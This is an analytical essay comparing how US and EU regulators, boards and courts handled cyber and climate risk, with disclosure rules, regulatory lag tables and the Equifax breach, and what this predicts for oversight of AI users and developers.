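# What the handling of cyber and climate risk predicts about AI oversight

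## How institutions take in a new risk

Over roughly fifteen years, cyberattacks and climate change went from marginal topics in corporate reporting to regular ones. Company boards, securities regulators, bank supervisors, courts and insurers took up both risks, mostly with tools designed for older problems such as fraud, bad loans and fire. The same institutions are now beginning to deal with artificial intelligence. How they handled the first two risks is evidence of how they will handle AI, though the evidence is much stronger for companies that use AI than for the few that develop the most capable models.

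### Boards, regulators and supervisors

Shareholders elect a company's board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive, decides how much risk the company will accept and watches how managers deal with that risk, but it does not run the business. Most directors work part-time and meet several times a year, so they rely largely on what others choose to tell them about a technical danger.

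The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes its job as protecting investors from misconduct, keeping markets fair and efficient, and helping companies raise money. Its main tool is disclosure. Companies that sell shares to the public must publish what investors need to know, above all in an annual report (Form 10-K). The SEC generally cannot order a manufacturer to buy better firewalls, but it can require the manufacturer to describe its defences and punish it if the description is misleading. In practice, the line between requiring disclosure and requiring action is blurry. In a February 2026 speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, SEC chair Paul Atkins objected that some disclosure rules work as mandates, because a company would rather set up a committee than explain to shareholders why it doesn't have one.

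Bank supervisors have far more direct power. Examiners from the Federal Reserve or the European Central Bank read a bank's internal files and question its managers. They can order the bank to fix weak controls or hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose money. Much of this is confidential, so outsiders see less of it than of an SEC filing.

### One company's paperwork

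*Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (Haapamäki and Sihvonen) compares three passages from the filings of AT&T, the American telephone company. The annual report of February 2024 includes a warning to investors, called a risk factor, that cyberattacks "may have a material adverse effect on our operations". Item 1C of the same report says that the board has handed oversight of data security to its audit committee and that a Chief Security Office runs the work day to day. In July 2024, AT&T filed a current report (Form 8-K) under Item 1.05, the heading for material cyber incidents, because intruders had copied records of customers' calls and texts from a workspace on an outside cloud platform. Unlike this incident report, which describes a specific event at AT&T, the risk factor could have appeared in almost any large company's filings.

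Materiality determines what goes into such filings. The SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rule (2023) repeated the courts' definition, under which a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important, or if it would significantly change the overall picture that investors have. The definition comes from *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.*, a 1976 U.S. Supreme Court case about shareholder votes. It doesn't require proof that the missing fact would have changed a vote, only that a reasonable shareholder would have given it real weight. The Court also warned against disclosing too much, which can bury shareholders in trivia, as Atkins (2026) recalled in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*.

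Materiality is a test of what matters to investors, so harm to other people can be very large and still immaterial if it never affects the company. When the intruders took customers' call records, those customers lost privacy, but the test counts that loss only as far as a shareholder would care about it, for instance because customers sue, leave, or prompt a fine.

Risk factors have a second use besides informing investors. The SEC's rule calls for the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky, and discourages generic ones. But a company that has warned of a danger can cite the warning in its defence when shareholders sue, so its lawyers have reason to list everything. That defence has limits. Ormsbee, Jensen and Goudreault (2026), in *SEC Risk-Disclosure Rule Changes Seem Certain & Are Certainly Troubling*, recount how Facebook told investors that improper access to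 user data "could harm our reputation" when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused such data. An appeals court let the shareholders' case go ahead, and Facebook paid the SEC $100 million to settle. (Ormsbee and her co-authors represent investors in suits of this kind.)

Inside a company, risk work usually follows the three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. The first line is the people who do the work and run the controls. At a telephone company, these are the engineers who operate the network and decide who may log in. The second line is specialists who advise those engineers, test the controls and challenge weak ones. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and answers to the board. The board hires and fires the head of internal audit and can meet that person without managers present. To stay independent, internal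 audit should not vouch for anything it recently ran.

Real companies separate the lines less neatly than the model does. AT&T's Chief Security Office is responsible for all aspects of network and information security, which probably puts first-line and second-line work in the same office. The IIA allows that, and concedes that the second line is never fully independent of management. Some regulated financial firms have less freedom, because statutes require separate reporting lines to the board. The IIA reissued the model in July 2026, and Mims (2026) notes in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that its core structure is intact.

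A new risk tends to get lost between departments. A break-in at a cloud supplier concerns purchasing, security and legal staff, and each may see only part of it. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals in which 60% of organisations had barely or not yet begun to coordinate their checks, and only 9% had a mature system for doing so. The survey came from Wolters Kluwer, which sells software for this purpose, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution.

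### Cyber, climate and AI

Cyber risk is the chance that somebody breaks into a company's computer systems, steals from them or shuts them down. The costs include lost business, ransom payments, repairs, lawsuits and a damaged reputation. Much of the risk comes through suppliers. The SEC cited a study by two security firms in which 98 percent of organisations used at least one vendor that had suffered a breach in the previous two years. A breach is an event with a date, so companies can report it. Unlike a debt, it also involves an adversary who can read the company's filings, and Haapamäki and Sihvonen therefore argue that vague disclosure about cybersecurity may be sensible caution rather than a sign of bad governance.

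Climate risk has two parts. Physical risk is damage from storms, floods, heat and rising seas, such as damage to a telephone company's exposed towers and cables. Transition risk is the cost of moving away from fossil fuels, including carbon taxes, more expensive electricity and coal plants that lose their value before they wear out. Both build up over decades, and it is often hard to say which part of a given loss climate change caused. A company's own emissions are a separate matter because they mostly harm other people, which economists call an externality. The materiality test counts that harm only if a tax, a lawsuit or a change in demand turns it into a cost for the company. In 2023 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, first included climate-related risks in its governance principles, which serve as the international standard for boards.

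"AI risk" covers two different kinds of risk. One arises at an AI user company, which buys or builds AI for its own business and does not train leading models. Its lending software may turn down applicants unfairly, its chatbot may promise a refund that the company does not offer, or an employee may paste trade secrets into an outside service. Boards have dealt with similar problems before. The company itself bears most of the harm, through complaints, lawsuits and lost sales, so its risk officer has the usual business reasons to manage these risks.

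AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the most capable general models. Their characteristic risk is that other people may use a model to attack computer systems or build weapons, or that the model may act in ways its makers did not intend and cannot easily stop. The victims may never have dealt with the developer, and their losses could exceed everything it owns. This risk can also reach other companies as cyber risk. The SEC noted in its 2023 cyber rule that researchers had used AI systems to create code for cyberattacks, and that people who cannot program could do the same.

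The cyber and climate precedents fit companies that use AI fairly well, since the concern in each case is harm to the business. They fit AI developers less well, because a developer's shareholders may profit from the same haste that endangers everyone else. Some companies, such as Google, both train leading models and use AI in their own offices. Google's board could manage the risks of using AI competently while missing the risks of developing it.

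### A sequence to test

The history of cyber and climate risk suggests a sequence. Experts warn about the risk, and a regulator publishes guidance that explains existing duties without adding new ones. Then something goes badly wrong, a binding rule follows, and companies build routines to comply with it. After some years, the regulator revises the rule or retreats from it. This sequence is a hypothesis, and even these two cases don't fit it neatly.

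Cyber risk follows the order best. The SEC issued guidance in 2011 and 2018, then a rule in 2023, which it justified partly by arguing that companies were still disclosing too little. The damaging event is harder to identify, and the record fits an accumulation of incidents better than a single shock. The SEC cited growing dependence on electronic systems, more attacks and higher costs. It also mentioned attacks on high-profile companies in 2022 and early 2023, but as developments since it proposed the rule in March 2022, so they cannot explain the proposal.

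For the compliance stage, Haapamäki and Sihvonen derive two predictions from accounting theory. Mandatory disclosure either gives investors new information about how well a company could withstand an attack, or produces standard text that satisfies the law and informs nobody. Their first-year evidence leans towards the second prediction, since markets hardly reacted to 3,440 of the new Item 1C passages, although investors may already have learned what mattered from other reports. Regulators are also discussing revisions. Commissioner Mark Uyeda has suggested streamlining the cybersecurity item, according to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*, and Atkins has ordered a review of the whole set of disclosure rules that includes it.

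At the SEC, climate risk never reached the stage where companies had to comply with new rules. The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) proposes to withdraw rules that the Commission had adopted but that never took effect.

A loose definition of the sequence would fit any case. Something bad has always happened before a rule, so an event should count as a cause only if it came before the proposal and the regulator cited it as a reason. A serious AI accident that led to no rule would count against the sequence, as would a binding AI rule that no serious AI accident preceded. The European Union's AI Act is arguably such a rule.

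### What two cases can support

The SEC issued guidance on both cyber and climate risk, and later adopted a separate disclosure rule for each. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to turn a short record like this into a probability. It treats every underlying rate as equally likely at the start, and after *s* successes in *n* trials puts the chance of another success at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With two successes in two trials, the estimated chance that another risk at the guidance stage will get its own rule is 3/4. That estimate is very uncertain. On the same assumption, the middle 90 percent of the probability for the underlying rate runs from about 37 to 98 percent. Only one of the two rules took effect, so if that is the test of success, the estimate drops to 1/2 and the range runs from about 14 to 86 percent.

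Even this gives the two cases too much weight, because the formula assumes independent trials, and the cyber and climate rules largely belong to the same episode of American politics. The SEC proposed both in March 2022, when Gary Gensler was chair, and both have since come up for reconsideration under Atkins.

The estimate depends more on which risks are compared than on the arithmetic. Cyber and climate are on the list because institutions took them up; risks that institutions ignored left no rules to study. The list omits pandemics. Covid-19 was extremely damaging, and SEC staff issued guidance on disclosing its effects, but the Commission never added a pandemic item to the annual report. Including that case makes the record two out of three and lowers Laplace's estimate from 3/4 to 3/5. One could also argue for comparing AI developers with nuclear power, aviation or new drugs. Those precedents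 point to a different kind of oversight, in which a government agency must approve the product or plant before it goes into use.

An explanation of why a pattern occurs is better evidence than a count of how often it does. For example, risk factors tend to grow long and vague. Atkins, who voted as an SEC commissioner in 2005 to put them in annual reports, expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". They are now among the longest sections. In 2020 the SEC tried to shorten them by requiring a summary from any company whose risk factors ran past fifteen pages. Many companies added the summary and kept the full text. This is what one would expect if risk factors are long because warnings have legal value, since the summary requirement did not change that value.

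That mechanism does not depend on the subject of the warning. AT&T's passage shows it for cyber risk. The generic risks that Atkins would move out of annual reports include natural disasters and new legislation, which are close to the physical and transition halves of climate risk. Cyber harm is sudden and has a culprit, while climate harm is slow and diffuse, so if the same habit appears in both, the law is a more likely cause than the nature of the risk. The law also applies to AI. By contrast, the fact that cyberattacks and AI both involve software gives no reason to expect any particular conduct.

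The liability explanation can also be tested. Atkins has suggested a safe harbour, a rule that would protect companies from liability for leaving out widely publicised events that affect most businesses. He hopes this would shorten risk factors. He has also suggested publishing a separate list of common risks, but Ormsbee and colleagues doubt that companies would trim their risk factors in response, because they would still want their own warnings as a defence in court. If the SEC adopted the safe harbour and AI passages then became short and specific, that would support the liability explanation, even though the pattern would have ended.

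Expectations based on precedent are useful only if they include what someone should see, who could see it, and what would count against them, as those below do. One expectation is that, while the liability rules stay as they are, most AI risk factors at large US-listed companies that use AI will be boilerplate that would fit almost any company. Anyone can check this by replacing the company's name with another's in the annual reports due in early 2027. The expectation is wrong if most of the passages stop making sense because they name particular systems, suppliers or failures.

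## The time from first warning to binding rule

Regulatory lag is the time from official recognition of a risk to a binding rule in force. It is traced through the dates of the first official document that treated the risk as a matter for companies, the adoption of a binding rule, its entry into force, and the first enforcement case.

| Risk and regulator | Official recognition | Binding rule adopted | Rule in force | First enforcement | Recognition to adoption |
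|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, SEC | October 2011 (staff guidance) | July 2023 | September 2023 | April 2018, under older law | 11 years 9 months |
| Climate, SEC | February 2010 (Commission guidance) | March 2024 | Never | None under the rule | 14 years 1 month |
| Cyber, EU | March 2009 (policy paper) | July 2016 (NIS directive) | August 2016; national laws due May 2018 | Differs by country | 7 years 3 months |
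| Climate, EU | October 2011 (policy paper) | October 2014 (reporting directive) | December 2014; first reports covered 2017 | Differs by country | 3 years |

The US timeline for cyber risk starts with the SEC's *CF Disclosure Guidance* (2011). Staff told companies that no disclosure requirement mentioned cyberattacks but that several could still cover them. They also noted that this was not a rule and that the commissioners had neither approved nor disapproved it. More than six years later, the commissioners issued their own guidance (SEC, 2018), which expanded the staff's advice and added material on internal procedures and on insiders who trade before a breach becomes public. The Commission adopted the binding rule on July 26, 2023, by three votes to two, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies* (2023). Larger companies had to start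 reporting incidents that December, and smaller ones in June 2024, about 12 years and 8 months after the staff's guidance, according to the dates in Akin Gump's *SEC Adopts Final Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2023).

The climate guidance of February 2010 also interpreted existing duties. The SEC adopted a rule in March 2024, put it on hold a month later and proposed in May 2026 to withdraw it (Deloitte, *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate Disclosure Rule*, 2026). The withdrawal was still pending in August, when public pension managers argued against it (Chemnick, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*, 2026). Since the rule never took effect, the climate lag strictly has no end date, and it had reached almost 17 years by December 2026. An average of "12 and 14 years" therefore treats the climate lag as if it had ended.

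Europe looks faster partly because the table counts only the time until the EU adopts a directive. Each member state must then pass its own law to carry it out. The NIS directive of 2016, the EU's first general cybersecurity law, required operators of essential services such as power grids and hospitals to secure their systems and report serious incidents to national authorities. The EU replaced it with NIS2 in December 2022 and gave countries until October 2024 to comply. A month after that deadline, the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states for missing it.

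The EU's 2014 reporting directive is only loosely comparable to the SEC's climate rule. It required large companies to report on environmental matters but mentioned greenhouse gases only in its preamble. Detailed climate reporting came with a second directive in December 2022, which the EU has since cut back. If the second directive is used as the endpoint, the European climate lag rises from 3 years to 11, close to the SEC's lag on cyber risk.

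The SEC was penalizing poor cyber disclosure five years before it had a specific rule. In April 2018 the SEC (2018) announced that Altaba, formerly Yahoo, would pay $35 million for failing to tell investors about the theft of data on hundreds of millions of accounts. Yahoo's security team had learned of the theft in December 2014, within days of the break-in. This was the first such case against a public company, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Yahoo’s Successor Settles First-Ever Case Involving SEC Charges* (2018), and the SEC brought it under the general law against misleading investors. The SEC took longer to use the new rule. JD Supra's *2024 SEC Cybersecurity Rule Updates* noted that the cases settled in 2024 concerned conduct from before the rule took effect. A January 2025 settlement with Ashford, an adviser to hotel companies, also concerned earlier conduct.

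### Why the SEC took so long

The SEC proposed its cyber rule on March 9, 2022, and its climate rule twelve days later, although it had issued its first guidance on the two risks 20 months apart. The proposals more likely came close together because Gary Gensler had become chair in April 2021, with a majority on the Commission that was willing to write rules, than because both risks happened to become ready for a rule at the same time.

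The 2018 guidance supports that explanation. Jay Clayton, then the SEC chair, had worried publicly that disclosure beyond what is material was helping to drive companies off the stock market. Bloomberg Law's *New SEC Cybersecurity Guidance Reflects Clayton’s ‘Light Touch’* described the guidance as far short of a formal rule. The commissioners approved it unanimously, but Haapamäki and Sihvonen note that several of them thought it insufficient. Although they all agreed that cyber risk mattered, the rule took another five years.

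Damaging events seem to have sped up guidance more than rules. Bloomberg Law's *SEC'S Guidance on Cybersecurity, Cyber Incident Disclosure* (2011) traced the staff's first guidance to costly attacks that same year on companies such as Sony and Epsilon, an email marketing firm. JD Supra (2011) pointed to a letter that five US senators sent that year. Later breaches, including Yahoo's and the 2017 theft of data on about 147 million Americans from the credit bureau Equifax, led to more guidance and some penalties, but no rule for years. This is unsurprising, because staff can publish guidance without a public comment period or a vote, which lets a regulator respond quickly after a scandal.

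Existing legal authority let the SEC penalise Altaba without waiting for a cyber rule, but it also made such a rule look unnecessary, which probably delayed it. The SEC cited a survey in which about 88 percent of the 500 largest US companies already had a cyber risk factor in their 2012 filings. By that count, the guidance had worked. The Commission did not formally argue otherwise until 2022, when it said that the level of detail varied widely between companies and that some mixed their cyber passages with unrelated material, where investors struggled to find them.

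The SEC's authority to issue its climate rule was in dispute. Three months after the SEC proposed the rule, the Supreme Court decided *West Virginia v. EPA*. That decision strengthened the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political weight. Under Paul Atkins, the SEC now applies that doctrine to the climate rule. It also argues that it may require only information comparable to the business and financial items that Congress listed in the 1930s. In *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Risk Disclosure Rule*, Dewey (2026) replies that the Securities Act lets the SEC ask for "such other information" as investors need, and that the SEC has gone beyond the list for decades, for instance with environmental risks in the 1970s. If a court accepted the SEC's narrow reading, any new disclosure item, including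 one on AI, would be harder to defend. An AI item modelled on the cyber rule would probably be easier to defend than one about harm to the public, because it would stay closer to the company's finances.

The SEC's climate rule came later than its cyber rule, although companies can measure greenhouse gas emissions in tonnes, by an accounting method that dates from 2001, and cyber risk has no agreed unit. Opponents objected to the cost of measuring emissions, and the SEC reduced the requirement until it covered only material emissions at some large companies. Even so, the SEC now estimates that withdrawing the whole rule would save companies about $4.9 billion a year. The cyber rule avoided the cost of measurement by asking companies to describe how they manage cyber risk and to report an incident within four business days of judging it material.

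Organised opposition to the two rules differed in scale and method. The cyber proposal drew just over 150 comment letters and the climate proposal more than 24,000. Business groups told the SEC that the cyber rule would be expensive and might show attackers where to strike. In response, the Commission dropped a requirement to disclose directors' cyber expertise and allowed delays for national security. Opponents of the climate rule filed nine court petitions within ten days of its release, including one from 25 Republican state attorneys general, according to ESG Today's *Court Orders SEC to Either Defend, Change or Repeal Climate Reporting Rules*. Even after the cyber rule was adopted, five banking and securities associations asked the SEC in April 2026 to rescind or narrow it, according to freewritings.law, a blog on securities law.

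### The AI laws so far

The EU and several US states already have binding AI laws. The table below compares the EU's AI Act and two state laws aimed at AI developers, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, with the older rules. The times run from formal proposal to adoption, so they leave out the years of guidance.

| Measure | Proposed | Adopted | Months | Companies' duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
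| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | 9 | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | 9 | January 2027 |
| SEC cyber rule | March 2022 | July 2023 | 17 | December 2023 |
| EU reporting directive, first | April 2013 | October 2014 | 18 | Financial year 2017 |
| EU reporting directive, second | April 2021 | December 2022 | 20 | Financial year 2024 |
| SEC climate rule | March 2022 | March 2024 | 23 | Never |
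| NIS2 directive | December 2020 | December 2022 | 24 | October 2024, where national law was ready |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | 38 | In stages from February 2025 |
| NIS directive | February 2013 | July 2016 | 41 | May 2018 |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act and the second reporting directive on the same day, April 21, 2021, but the AI Act took almost twice as long to become law. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during the negotiations. The release lengthened the process because the European Parliament and the member states then had to agree on duties for general-purpose models, which the original text had barely considered.

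The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its bans on certain uses have applied since February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The Act allowed the European Commission to fine those developers from August 2026. It originally set the same month for most duties on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying those duties to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

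California's SB 53 requires AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties that are due to start in January 2027. Dewey notes that the Trump administration issued an executive order, also in December 2025, aimed at preempting state AI laws on disclosure and liability. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but it can direct federal lawyers to challenge one in court.

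The SEC's handling of AI is roughly where its handling of cyber risk was in 2013 or 2014. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* describes two documents, neither of them a Commission rule. In June 2024 SEC staff said existing disclosure requirements could apply to AI, much as their predecessors had said about cyberattacks. In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended more specific AI disclosure, but the Commission had not turned that advice into a rule by late October 2026.

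Enforcement has again come before any specific rule. In March 2024, three months before the staff statement, the SEC announced that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, had agreed to pay a total of $400,000 over false or misleading claims about their own use of AI. Morgan Lewis' *Current Developments in SEC Enforcement for Public Companies* (2026) predicts that the agency will keep judging AI under existing law. The SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, said in October 2026 that his division was examining what AI companies tell investors. A company that exaggerates its use of AI therefore already runs a legal risk, whatever happens to the rulemaking.

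### Will AI rules simply lag?

Federal securities rules have so far lagged behind AI, which fits the common prediction that AI regulation will trail the technology as regulation did with earlier risks. California's SB 53 is a fairly clear exception. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. No publicly known AI incident had caused that much harm when Newsom signed the law, so SB 53 counts against the pattern in which a serious accident precedes a binding rule.

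The AI Act is a less clear exception, because the use of AI had already caused large harm before the European Commission proposed the law. In January 2021, three months before the proposal, the Dutch government resigned because tax officials had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. But the Commission based its proposal on a much wider set of possible harms to safety and rights, and no comparable disaster preceded the Act's duties for model developers.

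Several of the causes that slowed the SEC were weaker in California's legislature. A state legislature can require disclosure without finding authority in a statute from the 1930s, as the SEC had to. Legislators could also define which models the law covers by the amount of computation used to train them. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25. Computation is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, but it makes it easy to determine which companies must comply, and very few must. Opposition was also divided, since Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

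California acted quickly, but the law it passed was weaker than an earlier bill. SB 1047 would have required developers to undergo outside audits and be able to shut down their models, and Newsom vetoed it after much of the industry objected. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish their own safety plans and follow them. California's record is therefore better evidence that lawmakers can impose light duties before a disaster than that they can impose strong ones.

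SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to AI developers. The delay between warning and binding rule seen in cyber and climate risk has reappeared mainly for companies that use AI, which are also the companies those precedents fit best. The SEC offers them guidance, and in Europe the Commission wants to postpone the duties most likely to affect an ordinary employer or lender.

### What the start date does to the answer

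Regulators choose when to recognise a risk, so measuring their lag from official recognition, though convenient, can make a slow regulator look fast. If the SEC had ignored cyberattacks until 2021, its measured lag would be only two years.

The waits are far longer when counted from public warnings. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that global warming had begun, and the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. The SEC adopted its climate rules about 36 years later and its cyber rules about 35 years later. For AI, the starting point matters even more. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people might be unable to stop a machine whose purpose they had specified badly, 64 years before the EU adopted the AI Act. The lag is six years if counted from the European Commission's first AI strategy, in April 2018, and one year if counted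 from the May 2023 statement in which hundreds of researchers and executives compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

SB 53 shows the same problem on a smaller scale. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025 but added the main transparency duties in July, less than three months before Newsom signed it. The bill also revived part of SB 1047, which dates from February 2024. The legislature therefore took three, nine or twenty months, depending on which date counts as the start.

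For comparing risks within one institution, the guidance date is still the most useful starting point, because it marks when the regulator accepted the subject as its responsibility. The SEC's earlier lags are a poor guide to when an AI disclosure rule might arrive. Added to June 2024, they would put the rule in spring 2036 on the cyber precedent and summer 2038 on the climate one, but this assumes that risks move from guidance to rule at a fixed speed. The twin proposals of March 2022 suggest that the make-up of the Commission matters more.

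A forecast based on that cause gives a different date. The SEC's current majority wants fewer disclosure requirements, so the earliest likely start for an AI rule is under a new chair in spring 2029, and only if the presidency changes party. Gensler's SEC took about 11 months to propose its two rules and another 17 to 23 to adopt them. At that pace, the SEC would adopt an AI rule between mid-2031 and early 2032, seven to eight years after the staff statement. If the presidency doesn't change party, the wait will probably be longer.

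The SEC is therefore expected not to propose a separate AI item for annual reports before January 2029. Readers can check this in the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their proposals. An earlier proposal would count against the explanation if the Commission made it on its own initiative, but not if Congress ordered it. An order from Congress would still show that the SEC's internal politics are only one influence on the timing.

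## Board oversight: committees, expertise and what reaches directors

Many boards began overseeing cyber risk years before the SEC required them to describe how they do it. They usually start by assigning the risk to a committee, most often the audit committee, which already oversees the accounts and internal controls. Management names an executive to report on the risk, and that executive's staff prepare a dashboard, a page or two of figures such as how many systems lack the latest security fixes. Directors read it before a quarterly meeting, ask questions, and may then push for more money and authority for the executive.

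The later steps depend on the earlier ones. If nobody has listed a server, it will be missing from the dashboard, and directors can't ask about it. Outsiders see mainly the first step, because companies publish committee duties and directors' biographies but keep dashboards and minutes private. Most statistics on board oversight therefore measure that first step, which is the easiest to complete.

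### Equifax

Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee spent 14 months investigating the 2017 theft of data from the credit bureau Equifax and reviewed more than 122,000 pages of documents, according to the committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018).

Equifax's 2017 proxy statement, the document that companies send shareholders before the annual vote, shows that the board had already assigned information security to a technology committee. Even in 2018, only 10 percent of S&P 500 boards had one, according to EY's *7 questions boards should ask about 2026 proxy season*.

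Equifax's chief security officer reported to the chief legal officer and had no direct authority over the IT staff who had to carry out her policies. House staff called this an "accountability gap", according to Crowell & Moring's *Lessons From the House Report on the Equifax Breach* (2018). Equifax had moved security to the legal department because an earlier security chief and an earlier head of IT could not get along, and nobody moved it back when both jobs changed hands, according to SANS's *The Congressional Report on Equifax Hack*.

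Separating security from IT is acceptable in itself and fits the three lines model, but Equifax had not made clear who ran the controls. Patching (installing security fixes) worked "on the honor system", and the company relied on employees to declare which systems they owned.

On March 7, 2017, the makers of Apache Struts, free software for building websites, published a fix for a serious flaw. Equifax's security staff emailed more than 400 employees and told them to install it within 48 hours. Nobody installed it on the portal where consumers dispute errors in their credit files. Two scanning tools then failed to find the flaw there. Equifax had no complete inventory of its systems to check the scans against, and had turned down several internal requests to pay for one. According to IT World Canada's *Congress report*, the known flaw left systems at risk for 145 days. Once inside, the intruders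 found unencrypted user names and passwords. The portal needed three databases to work but had access to more than 40.

Equifax had a device to detect stolen data leaving its network, but the device could not read encrypted traffic because its digital certificate had expired. When Equifax staff renewed the certificate in late July, they saw suspicious traffic almost at once. House staff found that it had lapsed 19 months earlier, while according to a later Senate report the portal's certificate had been expired for eight months. Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring its most important internet domains. A monitor that cannot read traffic raises no alarms, so a dashboard that counts alarms shows the same result as it would for a quiet network.

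Equifax's chief executive, Richard Smith, learned of the intrusion on July 31. By his own testimony, he told the lead director on August 22, and the full board heard on August 24 and 25. Directors could have asked about patching long before then. A 2015 internal audit had concluded that "systems were not patched in a timely manner", and Senate investigators found that the company did not repeat the audit before the breach. The audit's finding did not bring enough money or authority to fix the problem.

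Smith told Congress that the breach happened largely because one employee had not forwarded an email about the fix. House staff identified the employee as Graeme Payne, a senior vice president (Carrier Management, 2018). If one unforwarded email can expose the data of half the country's adults, most of the fault lies with whoever designed the process.

House staff called the Equifax breach "entirely preventable". Surfing Complexity's *The Equifax breach report* (2018), a post on a software engineering blog, objects that this is hindsight bias. The objection has some force, because most large companies have late patches and expired certificates. The investigators studied only a company that was breached, so the case can't show how often the same faults do no harm. The objection is weaker against the narrower finding that Equifax knew two years before the breach that its patching was slow.

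After the breach, Equifax appointed a new security chief who reports to the chief executive, and in a 2019 settlement the company agreed to spend at least $1 billion on security over five years.

### Whether experts and committees help

In 2023 the SEC dropped its proposal to make companies disclose directors' cyber expertise, after companies objected that it would press them to recruit from a small pool of specialists, which would be hardest for small firms. The Commission accepted that managers design and run most cyber defences, and that directors with broad experience of risk can often oversee them, as they do other technical subjects. Item 1C instead requires companies to describe how the board or its committee learns about cyber risks. This is closer to what went wrong at Equifax, but a company can meet the requirement by stating that its security chief reports every quarter.

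Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches*, used hand-collected data on US companies from 2005 to 2014. They found that companies with a technology committee were more likely to report a breach in a given year than companies without one, which does not necessarily mean that the committees do harm.

Selection could produce this result even if committees work. Suppose heavily targeted companies have a 10 percent chance of a breach each year and other companies have a 2 percent chance. If only the heavily targeted companies set up committees, and the committees cut their risk by a fifth, their chance of a breach falls to 8 percent. That is still four times the rate at companies without committees, so committees would appear to increase the risk. New committees may also find and report breaches that the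 company would otherwise have missed.

Higgs and colleagues found that the association came mainly from young committees and weakened as committees aged. This may mean that committees learn. But if boards tend to set up committees after an unusually bad year, the following years would probably be better anyway.

Some evidence suggests that an executive's standing matters. *The Association between Top Management Involvement and Compensation and Information Security Breaches* (Kwon, Ulmer and Wang, 2013) found, in data from 2003 to 2008, fewer breaches at companies that gave their IT executive a place in top management. This fits Equifax, but a company that promotes its IT chief probably also cares more about security in other ways, which may explain the result.

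The climate evidence is more discouraging. *The effects of board characteristics and sustainable compensation policy on carbon performance of UK firms* (Haque, 2017) covers 256 non-financial companies from 2002 to 2014. It compares each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between companies, such as industry. Companies took up more carbon-reduction initiatives when their boards had more independent directors or more women, or when they tied pay to environmental and social goals, but none of these features was associated with lower emissions.

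In *Environmental Performance and Executive Compensation*, Berrone and Gomez-Mejia (2009) studied 469 US firms from polluting industries. Firms with an environmental committee did not reward their chief executives more for good environmental strategy than firms without one, and the researchers concluded that the committees were largely symbolic. Nobody has randomly assigned committees to companies, so this evidence doesn't settle whether they work, but it does suggest that having a committee is a poor predictor of what a company will do.

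### AI user companies

Boards are assigning AI oversight to committees much faster than the SEC is writing rules about AI. Niemann, of the accounting firm EY, compared what 80 Fortune 100 companies disclosed in 2024 and 2025.

| Share of companies disclosing | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI as part of the board's oversight of risk | 16% | 48% |
| At least one committee responsible for AI | 11% | 40% |
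| AI in directors' qualifications | 26% | 44% |

The audit committee oversaw AI at 21 percent of the companies, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *News Roundup October 31 2025* (2025). Niemann found that other committees tended to describe their AI work in more detail and more often wrote it into their charters, which suggests that some audit committees have simply added AI to a long list of duties. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (2026), a review of the 100 largest S&P companies from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, found that 54 percent disclosed board-level oversight of AI. Of those, 63 percent had assigned it to a committee, or about a third of all the companies reviewed.

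The figure for qualifications is weaker evidence of AI expertise than it appears. Morrison (2025), in *Cybersecurity & AI Disclosure Practices & Trends*, notes that it combines companies that have a director with AI experience (35 percent) and companies that list such experience as something they want (15 percent). Most of the companies that added AI to a biography did so for someone already on the board. The experience ranged from building AI software to earning a certificate in AI ethics. Part of the increase probably comes from rewritten biographies, though some of these directors have surely learned a good deal.

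Directors are less confident than the disclosures suggest. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) covered about 600 directors of US public companies, and 71 percent said their board needed stronger AI skills. Yet 81 percent called a candidate's cultural fit with the board very important, while only 27 percent said the same of specialised expertise. More than half thought at least one colleague should leave the board. Of that group, 36 percent said their board considered skill gaps when planning its next appointments.

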